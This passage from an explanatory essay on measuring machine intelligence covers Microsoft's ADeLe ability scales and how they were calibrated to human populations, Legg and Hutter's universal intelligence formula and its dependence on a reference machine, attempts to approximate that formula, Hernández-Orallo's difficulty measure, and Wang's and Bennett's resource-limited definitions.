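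Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to misread the paper, which reports an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right.

These results support the question ratings more strongly than the ability profiles, because the prediction program learned from each model's past answers and never used the model's profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that compares a model's abilities with a question's demands. At its best setting, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76, and its predicted success rates were off by about 11 percentage points on average. A profile is therefore a useful but fairly rough guide to how a model will do on individual questions.

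Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. The figure for guessing was one of the two most useful inputs for all three families of models, so the predictions partly reflected the fact that multiple-choice questions are easier. But using 18 separate scales does help. Predictions based on a single difficulty rating from GPT-4o, on a scale of 1 to 5, reached only 0.73 on familiar tasks.

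The scales are already too short for the strongest models. The best system in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly and often succeeded even at level 5. The study estimates its abilities above level 5 by extending the curve past the hardest questions, much as METR does for its longest time horizons. Predictions for new benchmarks also got worse, mainly for reasoning models, which companies now sell. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels without changing the existing ones, which would keep old and new results comparable.

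### Tying the levels to the world's population

ADeLe's levels depend on people more than they appear to. For the knowledge scales, Zhou and colleagues had in mind elementary, middle and high school, followed by undergraduate and graduate education. Based on how many people reach each stage, they adopted the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level. They applied this rule to every scale, including reasoning and attention, without testing it.

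Romero and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, tried to replace the rule of thumb with estimates for the whole world. They define a question's level as

level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population who would answer correctly, and B, the base, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. In base 10, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2, because 10² is 100. In base 5 it is at level 2.9.

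| Share of people who succeed | Level in base 10 | Level in base 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Romero and colleagues estimated the base for each scale by taking the questions on which the demand it measures was highest and comparing their ADeLe levels with the estimated share of people who could answer them. If the rule of thumb were right, every base would be 10.

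| Scale | Estimated base | How much rarer success becomes over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | About 290 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 times |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Hardly at all |

A system at level 4 in both volume and comprehension therefore hasn't reached the same human standard in both. Higher comprehension ratings barely affected how many people were likely to succeed. Questions with higher ratings for understanding other minds even seemed easier for people, though Romero and colleagues think this is because they had too few difficult questions.

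The starting point of the scale is also uncertain. A question that 1% of people can answer is at level 3 by ADeLe's rule of thumb, but at level 2 by Romero and colleagues' formula. This matters because Zhou and colleagues intend the levels to be a ratio scale, on which a level 4 question is twice as demanding as a level 2 question. If every level moved down by one, the order of the questions and the distances between them would stay the same, but those two questions would be at levels 3 and 1, making the first three times as demanding as the second.

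### Language models as a source of human data

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate the results. They gave a model each question with its correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test, and the share of them who got the question right. They then asked it what share of the world's population would answer correctly, telling it to consider things like age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

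The researchers tested this method on samples whose full results they already knew. They gave the models the results for part of a sample, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked them to estimate the results for the whole sample. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the five models were off by an average of three to four percentage points. Their adjustments helped, since using the smaller group's results unchanged would have given an average error of about seven points.

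They did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, with errors of 0.12 to 0.16. Their estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The smaller groups' own results correlated with those of the whole sample at 0.83, so using them unadjusted would have ranked the questions more accurately. TIMSS has a greater variety of questions and countries, which Romero and colleagues suggest made the task harder, and the world's population is more varied still.

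Small errors also matter most for the hardest questions. If 50% of people can answer a question and a model estimates 53%, the estimated level in base 10 is 0.28 instead of 0.30. If 1% can answer it and the model estimates 4%, the level is 1.4 instead of 2, and an estimate of 13% would put it at 0.9. The levels that would separate an unusually able machine from an ordinary person are therefore the hardest to estimate.

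Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have a Western and English-speaking bias, and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. This is a serious problem for a scale that is supposed to represent everyone. But researchers could keep the formula and replace the language models with real results for all but the rarest abilities if they tested a few thousand people from a representative range of countries.

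### Intelligence as reward across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. They thought IQ was unsuitable because it compares a person with a group, and no group of machines stays the same for long. Their starting point was the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

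intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and gets a reward if it is right. The best strategy is to always guess one, which is correct half the time.

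V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of complexity that Chollet later used in his definition. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A gets the maximum reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while agent B does the opposite.

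| Program lengths of the three environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3, 2 and 1 bits | 0.125 | 0.75 |

With the original lengths, A is more intelligent than B, although it succeeds in only one environment. Reversing the lengths makes B six times as intelligent as A, even though neither agent has changed.

The environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests treat 10 as the right answer, so Legg and Hutter argue that these tests already reward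 the use of Occam's razor.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on making good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The principle is easier to defend as advice for choosing between explanations than as a way to decide which abilities matter. A doctor works in a very complicated environment, but that is no reason to give medical skill less weight.

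### What the formula says about particular agents

Legg and Hutter compared several imaginary agents to see whether the formula gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does somewhat better, and one that also remembers earlier moves does better still. Planning also helps, as in an environment where an agent can either rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb it for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

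By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than the agent with the simple table. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complicated environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails at everything else. This fits the view that Deep Blue was skilled at one game without being intelligent in general.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical system that Hutter defined earlier and that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

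Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, which would help little in an arbitrary environment. Legg and Hutter thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs. A defender of the formula could accept such a result as a discovery about people, but those who regard people as the only agreed example of general intelligence would be more likely to conclude that something was wrong with the formula.

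### Why nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate K or the quantities in Chollet's formula exactly, because no general method can prove that a program is the shortest. A researcher who finds a 40-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 40, but a shorter program might exist. Even if every K were known, nobody could test an agent in infinitely many environments.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although they can check for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. Likewise, a definition of intelligence as a high score on a particular benchmark would be easy to game. This is a good defence of an incomputable definition if the ideal it describes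 is clear.

### The choice of programming language

The ideal is not fully clear, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula assumes a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a description of chess would take a few bits, so the formula would give chess a large weight.

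Changing languages adds at most the length of a translator to K, because a translator lets a program in one language run in another. Mathematicians usually consider this a minor problem, since an extra 100 bits hardly matters for a string of a billion digits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

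Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. But eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine gives it nearly the maximum score.

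Their argument uses machines with strange built-in assumptions. For example, nearly all the short programs in a language could describe worlds that reward an agent for pressing one button and stop rewarding it forever once it does anything else. An agent that only pressed the button would score close to the maximum. AIXI would also only press the button if it used this language, because it would expect any experiment to end its rewards permanently. It would therefore never find out that the real world was different.

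Nobody would seriously choose such a language, but excluding it requires a rule for deciding which languages are natural, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no satisfactory one. Choosing a reference machine is like choosing the mix of items in a benchmark, where changing the share of each type can change who scores highest. Legg and Hutter removed people from the definition, but someone still has to decide which tasks count most.

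### What approximations have achieved

Legg and Hutter suggested a practical test that would generate random programs, use each as an environment and combine the agent's rewards. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a version built with a very small programming language. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so a plain average of the rewards already gives simple environments more weight.

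They tried it on several agents, which scored in roughly the expected order. An agent that acted at random did worst, standard learning methods did better, and a scaled-down version of AIXI did best. This shows that researchers can use the idea to compare simple agents. It is weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence in general, because AIXI comes from the same theory as the test.

Comparing machines with people was a harder check. Also in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a similar test to people and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. The test used small artificial worlds in which some places were more rewarding than others. People and Q-learning did about equally well. But Q-learning could not hold a conversation or follow a written instruction, so few would conclude that it was as intelligent as a person. The worlds were probably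 too simple or too unfamiliar for people to use most of what they know.

### Universal psychometrics

Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on ADeLe and on the calibration to the world's population, wanted to measure the abilities of people, animals, machines and groups on common scales, without assuming that their abilities are structured in the same way. He called this broader aim universal psychometrics and set it out first with colleagues and later in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017).

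A central problem for this programme was how to define difficulty. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on how complex an environment is, and they pointed out that this is not the same as how hard it is. A very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy, because an agent can do nothing and still succeed. Hernández-Orallo therefore based difficulty on the solution. In a version that uses an idea from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, the difficulty of a task is the lowest value that any adequate solution gives for

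difficulty = length of the solution in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes to run)

Suppose the best solution to one task is a 12-bit program that takes 16 steps. The task's difficulty is 12 + log₂ 16, or 16. A second task has a shorter solution, 10 bits long, but it takes about a million steps, so the task's difficulty is 10 + log₂ 1,000,000, or about 30. A methodical search through possible programs would need very roughly 2¹⁶, or 65,000, steps to solve the first task and 2³⁰, or a billion, to solve the second. Difficulty is therefore an estimate of the work needed to find a solution without any prior knowledge.

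Including the running time also makes difficulty computable in principle, because a search can abandon any program that takes too long. But the result still depends on the programming language, and the search is practical only for small tasks, so nobody knows the shortest program for a task like writing a good legal argument.

The approach has had some success with simple puzzles. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo used a related measure to set the difficulty of letter series, in which the test-taker works out the next letter. People's scores fell as the calculated difficulty rose, even though the calculation used no human results. This is evidence that a measure of difficulty based only on the task can predict what people find hard. However, letter series are an unusually favourable case, because everyone who knows the alphabet starts with about the same relevant knowledge.

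Like this approach, ADeLe plots success against difficulty and uses the curve to measure ability. But it replaces the mathematical definition of difficulty, based on program length, with written descriptions that a language model can apply to almost any text question. This makes it far more practical, but it also brings back human judgement, since people chose the 18 scales and wrote the descriptions of each level.

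### Adaptation with limited resources

AIXI has unlimited computing power, and some researchers think this makes it a poor model of intelligence. The computer scientist Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real agent has limited memory, has to act before it has finished thinking, and may face unfamiliar kinds of problems. In Wang's view, agents need intelligence to cope with these limits, so a system that could check every possibility would not need it.

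Wang's definition separates intelligence from skill even more sharply than Chollet's does. A program that solves a puzzle by trying every combination is not intelligent, however high its score. A system that learns from its mistakes could be intelligent and still do badly at most tasks because it has had little experience.

Michael Timothy Bennett likewise describes intelligence as adaptation with limited resources and objects to judging software separately from the body or machine that runs it. The same program can do different things on different hardware, so its performance always depends on the hardware as well as the program. Bennett regards the dependence on a reference machine as one example of this problem.

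Bennett also disputes the role that Legg and Hutter give to simplicity. The shortest rule is not always the one that works best in new cases. He proposes choosing the "weakest" rule, the one that is sufficient for the known cases while ruling out as little else as possible. In a 2023 experiment with binary arithmetic, the weakest rules worked in new cases more often than the shortest ones. He also proved that weakness is the best guide if all the tasks in his framework are equally likely. This result depends heavily on that assumption, just as Legg and Hutter's formula depends heavily on its preference for simple environments.

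Neither Wang's definition nor Bennett's comes with an established test that could give GPT-6 Astra and a person comparable scores. But both suggest an experiment in which testers reduce a system's time, memory or data and see how quickly its performance falls, whereas most benchmarks measure only whether it succeeds. To compare machines with people this way, testers would have to decide which resources to count. A person uses far less energy than a large model to play an unfamiliar game, but has spent years learning about the world beforehand.
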